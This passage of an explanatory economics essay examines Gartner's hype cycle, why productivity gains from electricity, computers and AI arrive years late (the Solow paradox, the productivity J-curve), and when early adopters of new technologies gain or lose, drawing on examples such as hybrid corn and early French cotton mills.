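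The bias can also make disappointment look like a normal step towards success. Many people remember that Amazon's shares collapsed before the company prospered, but far fewer can name the online retailers whose shares fell as badly and never recovered. Someone studying only the survivors would find that most had crashed before they succeeded, but couldn't tell what proportion of all the companies that crashed went on to succeed.

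### The Economist's estimate

The Economist extended Mullany's work in *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (August 2024) by tracing breakthrough technologies over time. It estimated that perhaps a fifth go from innovation to excitement, then despondency, then widespread adoption, and that six in ten of those that fall into the trough never recover.

Together, the two figures imply that 50 of every 100 technologies enter the trough. Twenty of the 100 complete the cycle. If those 20 are the 40% that recover from the trough, then 20 ÷ 0.4, or 50, entered it. The other 30 that entered it stay there, and the remaining 50 technologies never follow the pattern.

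This calculation assumes that both percentages describe the same group of technologies, and that recovering from the trough means reaching widespread adoption. If 25 of 100 technologies recover but five of those only ever serve a small market, then about 63 (25 ÷ 0.4) entered the trough and 37 did not. The share that completes the cycle is also uncertain, hence the word "perhaps". If it is 15%, about 38 technologies entered the trough, and if it is 25%, about 63 did.

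The half that never follow the pattern include some technologies that spread without a crash, but others may never have attracted much excitement or may not have peaked yet. The figure therefore doesn't mean that half of all technologies succeed smoothly. Some of the 30 still in the trough could also recover with time, as gene therapy did.

The Economist's result is consistent with hype being common, since on these figures half of the technologies disappointed at some point. The recovery is the less reliable part of Gartner's curve, and a technology that has just entered the trough is more likely to stay there than to leave.

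### Growth without a crash

Cloud computing, in which customers rent computing power over the internet, is a popular example of steady growth. Sales at Amazon's cloud business rose every year, from about $3 billion in 2013 to about $108 billion in 2024. Yet Gartner placed cloud computing at the peak of its hype cycle in 2009. In a 2010 release on PresseBox, Gartner described it as "just topping the peak", and an article by Boughton reported that Gartner expected business users to become disillusioned soon.

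Mullany counted cloud computing among the few technologies that followed the cycle. That classification is defensible if judged by Gartner's view of expectations, but not if judged by sales. Customers may well have found early cloud services disappointing even as they bought more of them each year.

Solar power raises a similar difficulty, because an index of solar shares would show a crash that the installation figures don't. The world's solar capacity grew every year between 2010 and 2024, from about 40 gigawatts to about 1,900. But Q-Cells, a German company that had been the world's largest maker of solar cells, filed for insolvency in 2012, and the main subsidiary of China's Suntech followed in 2013. Overproduction had driven down panel prices, which ruined manufacturers but made solar power more attractive to everyone else.

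### Hype without recovery so far

Web3 is a proposed version of the internet in which users own digital goods and services through blockchains, shared records that no single company controls. Its best-known products were non-fungible tokens, certificates of ownership for items such as digital pictures. Monthly trading in these tokens fell by about 97% between January and September 2022. CMSWire's *Gartner Names 7 Hype Cycle Technologies* had listed cryptocurrencies, an earlier use of blockchains, at the peak of the hype cycle in the charts' 20th year. Bitcoin's price has since risen far above what it was that year, but few people use Web3 services day to day.

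Gerard thinks the trough is the worst time for blockchain promoters to cite the hype cycle, because at that point there is no evidence that the technology will recover.

Consumer 3D printing was on the same list of technologies at the peak. Enthusiasts expected printers to become household appliances that made spare parts and toys on demand. Stratasys, which made industrial 3D printers, bought the home-printer company MakerBot for about $400 million in 2013. Two years later, MakerBot cut about a fifth of its staff and closed its shops.

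3D printers have since become cheaper and easier to use. By early 2025, manufacturers were shipping about a million inexpensive ones every quarter, many of them to hobbyists. The market has recovered since 2015, but it still falls far short of the hope of a printer in every home. Industrial 3D printing became an established way to make parts for aircraft and medical implants. Whether 3D printing followed the cycle therefore depends on which market and which expectations are considered.

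The hype cycle has no fixed length, and CIO Wiki notes that some technologies go through several troughs. So supporters of a failing technology can always say that its recovery is still to come. Critics can make the opposite mistake by declaring a technology a failure after three bad years. A fair test would set the deadline and the required level of use beforehand, such as 10% of households owning a 3D printer by 2035.

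### Gartner's defence

Gartner presents the hype cycle mainly as a way to time decisions. According to one of its guides, the charts help companies avoid adopting or abandoning an innovation too early or too late. In 2003, Linden and Fenn advised companies not to invest in a technology just because it was hyped, or to ignore one just because it was falling short of early hopes.

That advice is sensible, and would be even if only a fifth of technologies completed the cycle. Raskino adds that companies which abandon a technology in the trough can fall behind if it later succeeds. He mentions food retailers that benefited from continuing to invest in online shopping and loyalty cards. These are successes, but a company deciding what to do in the trough also needs to know how often continued investment fails.

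Suppose continuing a disappointing project would cost a retailer £1 million, and a recovery would bring in £2 million. If the managers assume the project will recover, they expect to gain £1 million. If they apply The Economist's 40% recovery rate, the expected income is £800,000, and continuing loses £200,000 on average. If a recovery would bring in £5 million instead, the expected income would be £2 million, and continuing would be worthwhile even at 40%. Managers therefore need to know both the probability of recovery and the size of the reward, which the curve doesn't show.

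Gartner can point out that, besides drawing the curve, its analysts estimate how long each technology will take to mature and know things about particular products that an average recovery rate leaves out. If their judgements are good, clients might profit from them even though few technologies follow the curve. Testing this would mean comparing Gartner's dated forecasts with what happened, and with simple alternatives such as assuming that every technology has a 40% chance of recovery.

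### Where generative AI stands

Goldman (2024) notes in *Generative AI is getting kicked off its pedestal* that generative AI was on one of Gartner's charts by 2020. That was two years before ChatGPT made it famous. In August 2023, Gartner placed it at the peak of inflated expectations and predicted it would bring transformational benefits within two to five years. In August 2024, Gartner said generative AI had passed the peak, and in 2025 it put the technology in the trough on its chart for AI.

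In The Economist's *Welcome to the AI trough of disillusionment* (May 2025), Gartner analyst John Lovelock said many company bosses were sliding into the trough, which he expected to last until the end of 2026. In January 2026, Gartner forecast that worldwide spending on AI would grow by 44% that year to about $2.5 trillion, and Lovelock still placed AI in the trough for the whole year.

Many commentators had accepted the pattern by then. Kovanovic (2024) wrote in *The AI hype is ending* that generative AI had been following Gartner's cycle. Juan Pablo Mora-López, David Lopez-Lopez and Olga Rivera-Hernaez checked this in a study for the journal Electronic Commerce Research, using public data on venture capital investment, the number of new companies, website traffic, Google searches and worldwide media coverage. They reasoned that these should fall if people were losing faith in the technology.

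The researchers found growth, according to Esade's *Has the AI hype peaked?*, a summary from the business school where Lopez-Lopez works. Venture capital investment in generative AI kept rising while venture funding as a whole slowed, and the number of private AI companies worth more than $1 billion also rose. Media coverage fluctuated. Website traffic dipped between May and September 2023, which the researchers suspect was because of university holidays, and grew again as companies released better models.

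This is good evidence against the version of the cycle in which investment and public interest collapse, but weaker evidence about disappointment, because none of the five indicators compares what people expected with what they got. A company might expect an AI system to save 30 hours of work a week, find that it saves 10, and keep using it because 10 hours are worth more than the subscription. That company is disappointed, but it still adds to the traffic and sales figures.

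Each indicator is a flawed measure of satisfaction. Venture capitalists invest based on what they think a company will be worth years from now, so high investment could mean expectations are still inflated. People search for a product when they are curious about it or when it has gone wrong. Media coverage can rise because of bad news, which is why Gartner stopped labelling its vertical axis "visibility". Website traffic is the best evidence of use, but it is weak evidence of how much each visit helped, and it excludes AI built into other software.

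There were more direct signs of disappointment in 2025. The Economist's article cited a finding by S&P Global, a data provider, that the share of companies abandoning most of their generative AI pilot projects had risen from 17% to 42% in a year. The Swedish payments company Klarna was rehiring people for customer-service jobs after its boss admitted cutting too many. Yet the same article reported that some 800 million people a week were using ChatGPT, twice as many as in February.

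Even the abandoned pilots can be interpreted in more than one way. A company that tries ten uses of AI, drops seven and expands the other three would count towards the 42%, although it may be pleased with the result. Surveys that asked the same companies about their expectations before a project and the results afterwards would distinguish these companies from those that were disappointed.

Truong scored the sentiment and emotions in a large set of tweets about generative AI and concluded that the results validate the hype cycle. Tweets are a more direct measure of opinion than investment is. But the people posting may change over time. If early enthusiasts are replaced by workers worried about their jobs, average sentiment could fall without anyone becoming disappointed.

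Consumers and company bosses may have been at different stages, which a single point on a chart can't show. Generative AI has also changed a lot since Gartner put it at the peak in 2023. Esade suggests that frequent improvements keep resetting people's expectations. A company that gave up on a chatbot in 2024 and bought a much more capable system in 2026 would look like a recovery on Gartner's chart, even if its opinion of the first product never improved.

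## Why productivity gains arrive years after the technology

A technology can work well and still disappoint its buyers for years, because much of its value depends on changes they haven't made yet. The best-known example is the electrification of American factories. Manufacturers probably first drove machines with electric motors in 1883, but output per hour of factory work did not start growing much faster until after the First World War. Economic historians later compared this delay with the slow productivity gains from computers, and economists now make the same comparison with AI.

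### One engine for a whole factory

In most nineteenth-century factories, a single steam engine or water wheel powered every machine. It turned iron or steel "line shafts", usually three inches thick, that hung from the ceiling along the length of each floor. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) reconstructs this system from engineers' reports. Belts carried the motion to shorter shafts and then to the machines below, so the machines had to stand in rows parallel to the line shafts, even if the work called for a different order. The whole system turned all day, even when only a few machines were in use. A broken shaft could stop an entire room. A large plant might have thousands of feet of shafting and thousands of drip oilers for workers to fill.

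The first electric motors in factories replaced the steam engine and left everything else in place. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, the motors stood in the basement near the steam engines they had replaced, and one of them drove 1,200 looms through belts and shafts. The owners installed them to use cheap power carried by wire from a dam upriver, but the change made little difference to the people weaving upstairs.

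During the 1890s, some factories began dividing their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short line shaft, so that they could switch off an idle department. Devine reports that this "group drive" typically cut coal use by 20% to 25%. But energy made up only about 0.5% to 3% of production costs, so even a 25% saving on energy reduced the cost of a product by at most about 0.75%.

### A motor on every machine

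Larger gains came from "unit drive", in which each machine had its own motor. Managers could arrange machines in the order of the work, so materials travelled shorter distances. With the shafts and belts gone, overhead cranes could carry heavy pieces anywhere in the building, and light reached places the belts had shaded. Machines ran at steadier speeds, and a broken motor stopped only one machine. The US Government Printing Office found room for forty more presses without enlarging its building.

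In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker summarised manufacturers' reports that electric drive often raised output by 20% or 30%, or more, with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. The typical gain may have been smaller, because the reports came from enthusiasts at engineering meetings and nobody had compared their factories with similar ones that kept their shafts. Even a 5% gain, though, would have been worth far more to a factory than any saving on coal.

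Several obstacles slowed the spread of unit drive. It often required five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, because each motor had to handle its machine's heaviest load. Toolmakers had designed their machines for belts and pulleys, and in 1904 several of the largest lathe manufacturers had adapted only 30% of their products. Many small firms could not afford a private power plant and had to wait for electric utilities to reach them. Few manufacturers wanted to scrap equipment that still worked, so utilities had more success with companies putting up new buildings. One shoe factory in Maine was still turning line shafts with electric motors in 1962.

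Electric motors provided less than 5% of the power capacity for driving factory machinery in 1899, 25% in 1909, 53% in 1919 and 78% in 1929. These figures include motors that turned old line shafts. Devine concluded that unit drive, in which each machine has its own motor, became the most common method only after the First World War. He had no direct count and relied on engineering debates, textbooks and the design of machine tools. So in 1909 a quarter of the capacity was electric, but a much smaller share of factories had reorganised their work around electricity.

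### The surge of the 1920s

American manufacturers' output per hour of work rose by 12% between 1909 and 1919, and by 72% over the next ten years. Their output per unit of capital halved between 1879 and 1919, then rose by about half by 1929. Total factor productivity (TFP) combines the two measures by comparing output with the combined input of labour and capital. In *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, David and Wright (1999) found that manufacturing TFP grew by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929, compared with less than 1% a year over the previous three decades.

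The economic historian Paul David had already linked this surge to electricity in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the essay that made the comparison famous. (A dynamo is an electric generator.) David found a strong statistical association between the surge and the spread of motors that drove individual tools and machines, and he estimated that this spread accounted for about half of the acceleration in manufacturing TFP.

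Slow adoption can hide even a large gain. Suppose unit drive raises a factory's output per worker by 25%. If 5% of factories install it over ten years, average output per worker across the industry rises by 1.25%, or about 0.1% a year, which would be hard to notice amid the business cycle. If another 60% install it over the following ten years and each gets the same 25% gain, the average rises by about 15%, or 1.4% a year.

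The economist Richard Langlois thinks America's tolerance for "creative destruction", in which new firms and methods displace old ones, may explain the productivity growth of the 1920s better than electrification or the car. In a passage quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2023), he notes that productivity grew across many sectors. Supporters of the electrical explanation cite the same breadth, because a technology that almost every industry uses should raise productivity in almost every industry. The breadth of the growth therefore can't settle the argument.

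David and Wright also reject a purely technological explanation. Wages had risen sharply during the war, and new laws restricted immigration in 1921 and 1924, so employers had more reason to save labour. Industries that were already growing quickly could also afford both new motors and other improvements, so the statistical association could overstate the motors' effect. There is good evidence that unit drive made better factories possible, but weaker evidence of how much of the national surge it caused.

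### The Solow paradox

In July 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked in a book review, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." This contrast between rapid innovation and poor productivity growth became known as the Solow paradox, or productivity paradox. The paradox got worse over the next few years. *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) reports that American total factor productivity grew by only 0.11% a year between 1988 and 1996, nearly two percentage points slower than between 1950 and 1972.

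Productivity growth had slowed well before desktop computers were common, so they could not have started the slowdown. Economists were puzzled that heavy spending on computers had not reversed it. They offered three main explanations: the statistics were wrong, there were still too few computers to matter, and companies had not yet reorganised around them.

#### Errors in the statistics

Statisticians estimate growth in real output by subtracting price increases from growth in sales. If sales rise by 5% and prices by 3%, they estimate that real output grew by about 2%. But if one percentage point of the price increase reflects better products, true inflation was only 2% and real output grew by about 3%. Productivity growth therefore looks too low when statisticians don't account for better products.

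An official commission had estimated that America's consumer price index overstated inflation by 1.1 percentage points a year. David tested whether such errors could explain the productivity slowdown. TFP had grown by about 1.4% a year between 1929 and 1966, but by only 0.04% a year between 1966 and 1989. Adding between 0.6 and 1.1 points to the later figure raised it to between 0.64% and 1.14%, which still left a slowdown. Even this calculation favored the measurement explanation, because it corrected only the later period. If statisticians had been making the same error all along, the correction would raise both figures equally and explain none of the slowdown.

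The errors might have grown over time as the economy shifted toward services such as finance and retailing, which are harder to measure than steel and wheat. Hard-to-measure industries averaged about 50% of private output between 1947 and 1969 and about 60% between 1969 and 1990. But this shift explained only about 12% of the productivity slowdown. David thought the faster arrival of new products was a more promising explanation. New products often fall in price most quickly just after they go on sale, and statisticians were slow to add them to price indexes. He found signs that new products had become a much larger share of what supermarkets stocked, but he did not calculate how much this had distorted the productivity figures.

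#### Too few computers

The economist Daniel Sichel argued in 1997 that computers were too small a part of the economy to have much effect on growth. A standard way to estimate an input's contribution to growth is to multiply its growth rate by its share of national income. Between 1987 and 1993, the stock of computer hardware grew by about 17% a year and earned about 0.9% of national income, while the stock of software grew by about 15% a year and earned about 0.7%. Their combined contribution was therefore (17% × 0.009) + (15% × 0.007), or about 0.26 percentage points of growth a year.

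Sichel's observation is a good reason not to expect too much from computers in the late 1980s, but it holds only if they earned no more than an ordinary return. If computers were as transformative as their promoters claimed, they should also have produced benefits that their owners could not capture, which would have raised total factor productivity (TFP). David accepted that the observation might be valid but said it did not explain why TFP growth had collapsed.

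Computers' share of the services that American businesses obtained from their durable equipment rose from about 0.6% in 1979 to about 14% in 1990. David judged that computers had spread about as far through the economy by the late 1980s as electric power had through American manufacturing by the start of the twentieth century, some twenty years before productivity surged.

#### Slow reorganisation

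David favoured the third explanation but argued that all three were partly right. He thought the personal computer's development had made reorganisation harder. In the 1970s, manufacturers sold machines for particular jobs, such as word processing. Personal computers replaced many of these machines in the 1980s because they were more flexible, but they were not designed to improve any one task or the work of a whole group.

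Companies therefore began with whatever was easiest. Office workers produced better-looking reports and presentations, and many businesses used their new computers as terminals for an older central machine. As with the motors in the basement at Taftville, the equipment was new but the work was much the same. Some benefits, such as airline reservation desks that were open all night, helped customers but were not counted as extra output.

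David expected productivity to recover but did not think this was inevitable. He used the term "technological presbyopia", or long-sightedness, for seeing a technology's distant future clearly while overlooking the obstacles in between. He considered dismissing the technology as worthless when its early promises fail to be the opposite form of the same mistake. This resembles Amara's law, but David also explained what causes the delay.

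#### The upturn

Between 1995 and 2004, American output per hour grew by about 3% a year, roughly twice the average of the previous two decades. The reorganisation explanation predicted an upturn like this, but so did Sichel's, because businesses owned far more computers by then. The timing alone therefore cannot show which explanation was more important.

The gains were also less widespread than those of the 1920s. In 2001 the McKinsey Global Institute, a consultancy's research arm, traced almost all of the net acceleration since 1995 to six sectors, including retailing, wholesale trade and the manufacture of computers and chips. Productivity growth slowed again after about 2005, even though companies kept buying computers and reorganising their work.

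### The productivity J-curve

Reorganising a business takes time and money, but national accounts often leave out the assets this creates. Intangible investment is spending on assets without physical form, such as software, training and redesigned work. Statisticians now count software as investment, but they treat most training and reorganisation as a running cost. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) argues that this omission makes productivity growth look too low while companies are building intangible assets and too high when they later benefit from them.

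The model extends growth accounting, a method that divides the growth of output into the part due to extra inputs and the part left over. The ordinary calculation is:

M = y − ak − bh

Measured growth in total factor productivity (TFP) is M = y − ak − bh, where y, k and h are the growth rates of recorded output, ordinary capital and hours worked, and a and b are the shares of income that go to capital and labour. If output grows by 4%, capital by 3% and hours by 1%, and the shares are 0.3 and 0.7, then M is 4% − 0.9% − 0.7%, or 2.4%.

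A simplified version of the correction for unrecorded intangibles is:

T = M + (I/Y)i − (R/Y)u

T is corrected TFP growth and Y is recorded output. I is the value of the unrecorded intangible assets that companies build during the year, and i is its growth rate. R is what the existing stock of these assets contributes to output in a year, and u is the growth rate of that stock. The first correction adds output that statisticians missed, and the second subtracts the contribution of an input they missed.

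Soon after a technology arrives, companies rapidly increase their intangible investment but have not yet accumulated much intangible capital. Leaving the investment out of output therefore has a larger effect than leaving the capital out of inputs, and measured productivity growth is lower than true growth. Later, investment levels off while the stock of capital is large and still growing, so the missing input has the larger effect and measured growth is higher than true growth. Once investment and the capital stock have both settled down, the two errors can roughly cancel out.

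#### A firm that redesigns its work

Suppose a firm's 100 workers make 100 units a year. The firm buys no new machinery, but for two years it moves ten workers into a team that redesigns its processes. The other 90 still make one unit each a year. Recorded output falls to 90 while the wage bill stays the same, so measured productivity falls by 10%.

If the ten workers produce something worth as much as what they would otherwise have made, the firm builds an asset worth ten units in each of the two years. Its true output is 100 units, and its efficiency has not changed. In the formula, M is −10% and the first correction is 10 ÷ 100, or +10%, so T is zero.

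In the third year the team returns to production and the firm starts using the new process. The asset is now worth 20 units. Suppose 20% of it becomes outdated each year and the owners expect a 10% return. To cover both, it must earn 30% of its value, or six units, and output rises to 106.

| Year | Workers making units | Recorded output | Unrecorded asset built | Measured productivity | Corrected productivity |
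|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 90 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| 2 | 90 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| 3 | 100 | 106 | 0 | 106 | 100 |

Measured productivity rises 17.8% in year 3, from 90 to 106. About 11.1 points (10 ÷ 90) come from workers returning to work that statisticians record, and the other 6.7 points (6 ÷ 90) come from using the asset. Neither is an improvement in efficiency on this definition, because the firm is earning an ordinary return on work it already paid for. In year 4 the asset is worth 16 units and contributes 4.8, so recorded output falls to 104.8 unless the firm invests again.

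The extra units in year 3 are real, but economists who leave out the asset overstate how much of the increase comes from greater efficiency. If the new process had raised output to 120 instead, six of the extra 20 units would be an ordinary return, and the other 14 would be a true gain in efficiency.

The example also assumes that the redesign succeeds. If the redesign had been useless, measured productivity would have been the same as in the example for years 1 and 2, then returned to 100. So an early fall in productivity does not prove that the redesign will succeed.

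#### How large the error might be

Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied their method to American data, adjusting for intangibles related to computer hardware and software. They found that the level of total factor productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official figure. Spread evenly over 30 years, a gap of this size would add about half a percentage point to annual productivity growth.

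Nobody can observe these assets directly, so the researchers inferred their size from companies' share prices. If a company's market value rises by much more than it spent on computers, the difference may reflect the training and new processes that go with them. It may also reflect a lack of competition or an overheated stock market, so the size of the correction is less certain than its direction.

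### Goldman Sachs's estimates from the computer era

In July 2026, Goldman Sachs economist Elsie Peng published an estimate of how long a J-curve lasts. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman economist offers a reality check on AI adoption*, reports that she compared industries' spending on information and communications technology with their later productivity. The spending modestly reduced productivity growth for the first four years, and gains became statistically significant (unlikely to be due to chance) only after eight years. The effect peaked in year 12 at roughly 0.6 percentage points.

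Peng identified three causes of the delay. Semiconductors and telecoms equipment remained expensive throughout the 1980s. Many uses, especially the internet, became valuable only when enough people had joined. The third and largest obstacle was that companies had to reorganise. Peng estimated that using each dollar of hardware well required at least $1.70 of intangible investment, including software, data systems and changes to the way people worked. Spending on reorganisation did not rise quickly until the mid-1990s, and the industries that gained most were those that spent most on redesigning work, not those that adopted the technology first.

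Lichtenberg applies Peng's timetable to AI by treating the release of ChatGPT in 2022 as equivalent to the personal computer's commercial launch in 1981. This puts the first significant gains eight years after the release, around 2030, and the peak twelve years after it, around 2034. But the same method doesn't work well for personal computers, because it gives 1989 and 1993, which both fall in the period when David found almost no TFP growth.

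At least two explanations could reconcile these dates. The eight years may start when an industry begins to invest heavily, which can be long after the first product goes on sale. Or some industries may have gained by 1989, but too few to affect the national figures. Either way, a national acceleration in 2030 would be early by the standard of personal computers, whose productivity boom came about 15 years after their launch.

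The estimates also rely on one technology in one country. Economists who study general-purpose technologies mostly agree on only two modern examples, electricity and computers. Two cases show that long delays happen, but they are too few to predict how long the next one will be.

### Why AI's delay might be shorter

Two of Peng's three causes look weaker for AI. *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, a spring 2026 review by Baily, Byrne and colleagues, describes how quickly computing costs have fallen. In 2007, a $349 graphics processor, the type of chip that runs most AI, could perform 0.3 trillion calculations a second. In 2024, a $299 one could perform 15.1 trillion, so the same amount of computing cost about 98% less. Better methods also halved the cost of training a model of a given size about every eight months up to 2024.

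AI also depends less on a critical mass of users. Email is useless to someone whose colleagues don't have it, while a chatbot can help the first person in an office who tries it. People can give it instructions in ordinary language and use it on the computers, phones and networks they already have, whereas electric motors required wiring and often a new building.

AI could also make the intangible investment cheaper. Baily and colleagues point to coding agents, which can find errors in a program, modify its files and run tests. Such agents could help connect a company's databases or rewrite its old software, which is part of the work that slowed the adoption of computers. Suppose that 90 cents of Peng's $1.70 pays for software and data systems and 80 cents for retraining and reorganisation. If AI halves the first part, the total falls to $1.25, because the cost of meetings, training and deciding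 who does what stays the same.

Baily and colleagues see suggestive evidence that generative AI is both a general-purpose technology and an "invention in the method of invention", one that makes research itself more efficient. If so, its gains could continue for longer than those of a single new product. They would not necessarily start sooner, because a general-purpose technology leads to further inventions that take time to develop. A drug that AI helps to discover in a week may still need years of clinical trials.

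### Why it might be longer

In case studies of software and information services, healthcare, finance and electricity supply, Baily and Aidan Kane found that regulation, skill shortages and high costs often slowed adoption. Computer programmers took up generative AI quickly, but hospitals and power companies face stricter rules, and their mistakes can do more harm. The delay in national productivity gains will therefore depend on how much of the economy can adopt AI as quickly as programmers did.

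Employees may also resist. Lichtenberg cites an April 2026 survey of 2,400 office workers by the AI company Writer and the research firm Workplace Intelligence, in which 29% admitted sabotaging their employer's AI strategy. Both firms have a commercial interest in the subject, and respondents may have interpreted "sabotage" loosely. But 30% of those who admitted sabotage said they didn't want AI to take their jobs, which is a reason to resist however good the product becomes.

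Goldman Sachs's economists have reported mixed evidence on investment in reorganisation. In May 2026, Semafor's *AI spending likely higher than suggested, analysts say* covered a note in which they said that spending on software and new ways of working was growing alongside spending on data centres. In July, Peng found that AI hardware investment was rising faster than computer investment had at the same stage, but that investment in reorganisation appeared to be rising more slowly than in the 1990s. Companies usually record spending on reorganisation as a running cost, so official figures may miss much of it.

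A rough calculation still suggests a large gap. According to the May note, investment in data centres and other infrastructure was expected to reach about $700 billion in 2026. At $1.70 of intangibles per dollar, this would require about $1.2 trillion of intangible spending. Lichtenberg reports that a survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta implies AI-related intangible spending of roughly $280 billion in 2026, or 40 cents per dollar of infrastructure. The two amounts may not cover the same companies or countries, and customers don't have to reorganise in the year a data centre opens. In the computer era, reorganisation spending lagged hardware by about a decade. If AI follows that pattern, much of this spending is still to come, along with the accompanying fall in measured productivity.

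Rapid improvement in a technology can also delay its productivity gains. David observed that relentless innovation disrupts the routines through which people become efficient. A company that takes 18 months to redesign its customer service around one AI model may find that newer models can do the work more simply. It can then keep an outdated process or pay for another redesign. A competitor that waits avoids paying for the first redesign but gets no practice at reorganising.

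## When early adopters gain and when they lose

A company that adopts AI early makes mistakes that later adopters can avoid, but it also starts learning sooner. Whether it ends up ahead depends on how long that learning stays useful and how easily competitors can copy it. Farmers, mill owners and manufacturers who adopted new technologies early have had very different results.

### Why an early start can pay off late

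Workers usually get faster and make fewer errors as they repeat a process, so a firm's costs depend partly on how much it has already produced. In the 1960s, the Boston Consulting Group told manufacturers that unit costs fell by 20% to 30% each time cumulative output doubled. Suppose the figure is 20% and a factory's thousandth unit costs £100. The 2,000th will cost £80, the 4,000th £64 and the 8,000th about £51. The factory can then sell at £60 and make a profit, while a competitor that has made only 1,000 units would lose money at that price. But the early firm's first units cost the most to make, so its accounts may have looked worst while it was building its advantage.

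McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, expect something similar when factories adopt AI. Their example is an algorithm that adjusts the settings on a production line. It has to try some settings that turn out to be worse, and the factory loses output while it does. A busier factory can run more trials and find good settings sooner.

Early adopters also accumulate data. A program that inspects products for faults needs pictures of faults, and a factory collects those only as it runs. This advantage is limited because extra data helps less and less. If forecasting errors shrink with the square root of the amount of data, a firm needs four times as much data as its rival to make errors half as large.

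Redesigned work and employees' skills are harder for a rival to buy than software. A hospital that has spent two years finding out which letters an AI system can safely draft has knowledge that doesn't come with the software. Time alone is not enough, though. Peng found that the industries that adopted computers first were not the ones that gained most.

### What can cancel the advantage

An early buyer takes a risk that a later one can avoid. Suppose a firm can spend £100,000 on a system that has an even chance of being worth £180,000 or £40,000. Its average value is £110,000, so buying now gains an average of £10,000. If the firm waits a year and learns from others which figure is right, it will buy only in the good case, for an average gain of £40,000. Waiting is better unless the delay costs more than £30,000.

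Motu, a New Zealand research institute, applies this reasoning to farmers considering new methods. When they can't recover the cost of adopting, waiting may make sense until the expected benefits are much larger than the costs. Motu adds that early adopters produce information for everyone else but don't consider its value to others when they decide. If every firm waits for another firm's results, none of them will get that information.

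Later versions of a technology may be better and cheaper. A company that has reorganised its work around an early version may keep using it because switching would be expensive, a situation economists call lock-in. Meanwhile, its rivals can hire its experienced staff or copy what worked.

### Hybrid corn in America

The economist Zvi Griliches carried out a classic study of why some people adopt a technology before others. Hybrid corn comes from crossing specially bred parent plants, and it yielded about 15% to 20% more than ordinary corn. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, analysed the share of corn land that farmers planted with it in 31 states and 132 smaller districts. He summarised each area's record with an S-shaped curve:

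P = K ÷ (1 + e^−(a + bt))

P is the percentage of corn land planted with hybrids in year t, and K is the ceiling it eventually reaches. The number b sets the speed of adoption, and a sets its timing. The share rises from 12% to 88% of the ceiling in four years if b is 1, and in eight years if b is 0.5. Adoption was especially fast in Iowa, where the share rose from 6% in 1935 to 90% in 1940.

Southern farmers adopted hybrid corn later, partly because they had no suitable hybrids to plant. Breeders had to develop separate hybrids for each region, and seed companies went first to the areas where they expected the largest profits. Good hybrids began to appear in the South only in the mid-1940s, as Griliches explained in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (1960).

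Once hybrid seed was available, farmers switched faster where they had more to gain. A 15% improvement adds nine bushels an acre on land that yields 60, but only three on land that yields 20. If the extra cost of the seed equals four bushels an acre, the farmer on the better land gains five bushels an acre and the other loses one. In the dry western parts of Kansas, Nebraska and South Dakota, hybrids levelled off at 30% to 60% of corn land because they were unprofitable on much of the rest.

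Farmers could also limit their risk by planting hybrids on only part of their corn land, as almost all of those in Iowa did when they first tried them. Farmers who waited got some compensation in better, cheaper seed. Looking back on this work, Griliches named hybrids' rising relative yields and falling price as major forces behind their spread.

Griliches warned that innovations like hybrid corn could widen the gap between rich and poor regions, because the best areas got them first, adopted them faster and gained more from them. Iowa already had better corn land than Alabama, so its early start doesn't explain all of its lead. Griliches compared areas, not the profits of early and late adopters on similar farms, so we can't tell from his study how much a farmer gained from being first.

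### Cochrane's treadmill

The agricultural economist Willard Cochrane argued in 1958 that the reward for being first is temporary. Weltagrarbericht's *Historical Analysis of the Effectiveness of AKST Systems in Promoting Innovation* summarises his theory, which he called the treadmill. The first farmers to use a better method produce more while the price is still high, so they make unusually large profits. As others follow, total output rises and the price falls. Farmers who haven't adopted the method then earn less for the same work, so they must adopt it or eventually give up farming.

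In an invented example, a farmer grows 1,000 bushels at a cost of $3,600 and sells them for $4 each. A new seed adds 200 bushels to the harvest and $100 to the cost.

| Stage | Price per bushel | Profit with new seed | Profit with old seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has adopted | $4.00 | – | $400 |
| One farmer has adopted | $4.00 | $1,100 | $400 |
| Nearly everyone has adopted | $3.25 | $200 | −$350 |
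| Some farmers have left | $3.42 | about $400 | −$180 |

At every stage, each farmer is better off adopting new technology, but those who remain end up with the same profit they started with, while consumers get cheaper corn. Teigen reached a similar result in *Agricultural Policy, Technology Adoption, and Farm Structure*, using an economic model for the US Department of Agriculture. In the model, new technology let fewer farms produce more at lower cost, and profit per farm ended up about the same.

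Landowners can take part of the gain as well. Levins (2001) notes in *An Essay on Farm Income* that American farmers' net income less than tripled between 1951 and 1997, while the income of landlords who did not farm rose tenfold. He argues that farmers compete for a fixed amount of land, so they bid up rents until they keep just enough to stay in business. Landlords' income may also have grown faster because more land was rented.

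Early adopters lose their gains fastest when many firms sell the same product and customers don't buy much more of it when the price falls. Translation agencies might be in this position if they can all buy the same AI system. The first agency to use it would charge its old prices and keep the savings until competitors offered the same service for less. Where lower prices increase demand a lot, as they might for custom software, sales could grow enough to benefit both early and late adopters.

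### The first French cotton mills

Early French cotton mills struggled more than the first farmers to plant hybrid corn. Before mechanisation, people spun cotton at home. The new machines needed water power and close supervision, so owners had to build factories, and nobody yet knew how best to design them. *Technology Adoption and Productivity Growth* (Juhász, Squicciarini and Voigtländer, 2020) uses government surveys to compare 340 French mills in 1806 with 528 in about 1840.

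The early mills varied widely in productivity. In 1806, a mill at the 90th percentile produced 8.7 times as much per worker as one at the 10th. By 1840 the ratio had fallen to 3.2. Juhász and colleagues estimate that output per worker grew 82% over the period, mainly because bad mills closed and better ones opened. Only about 5% of the 1806 mills survived to 1840.

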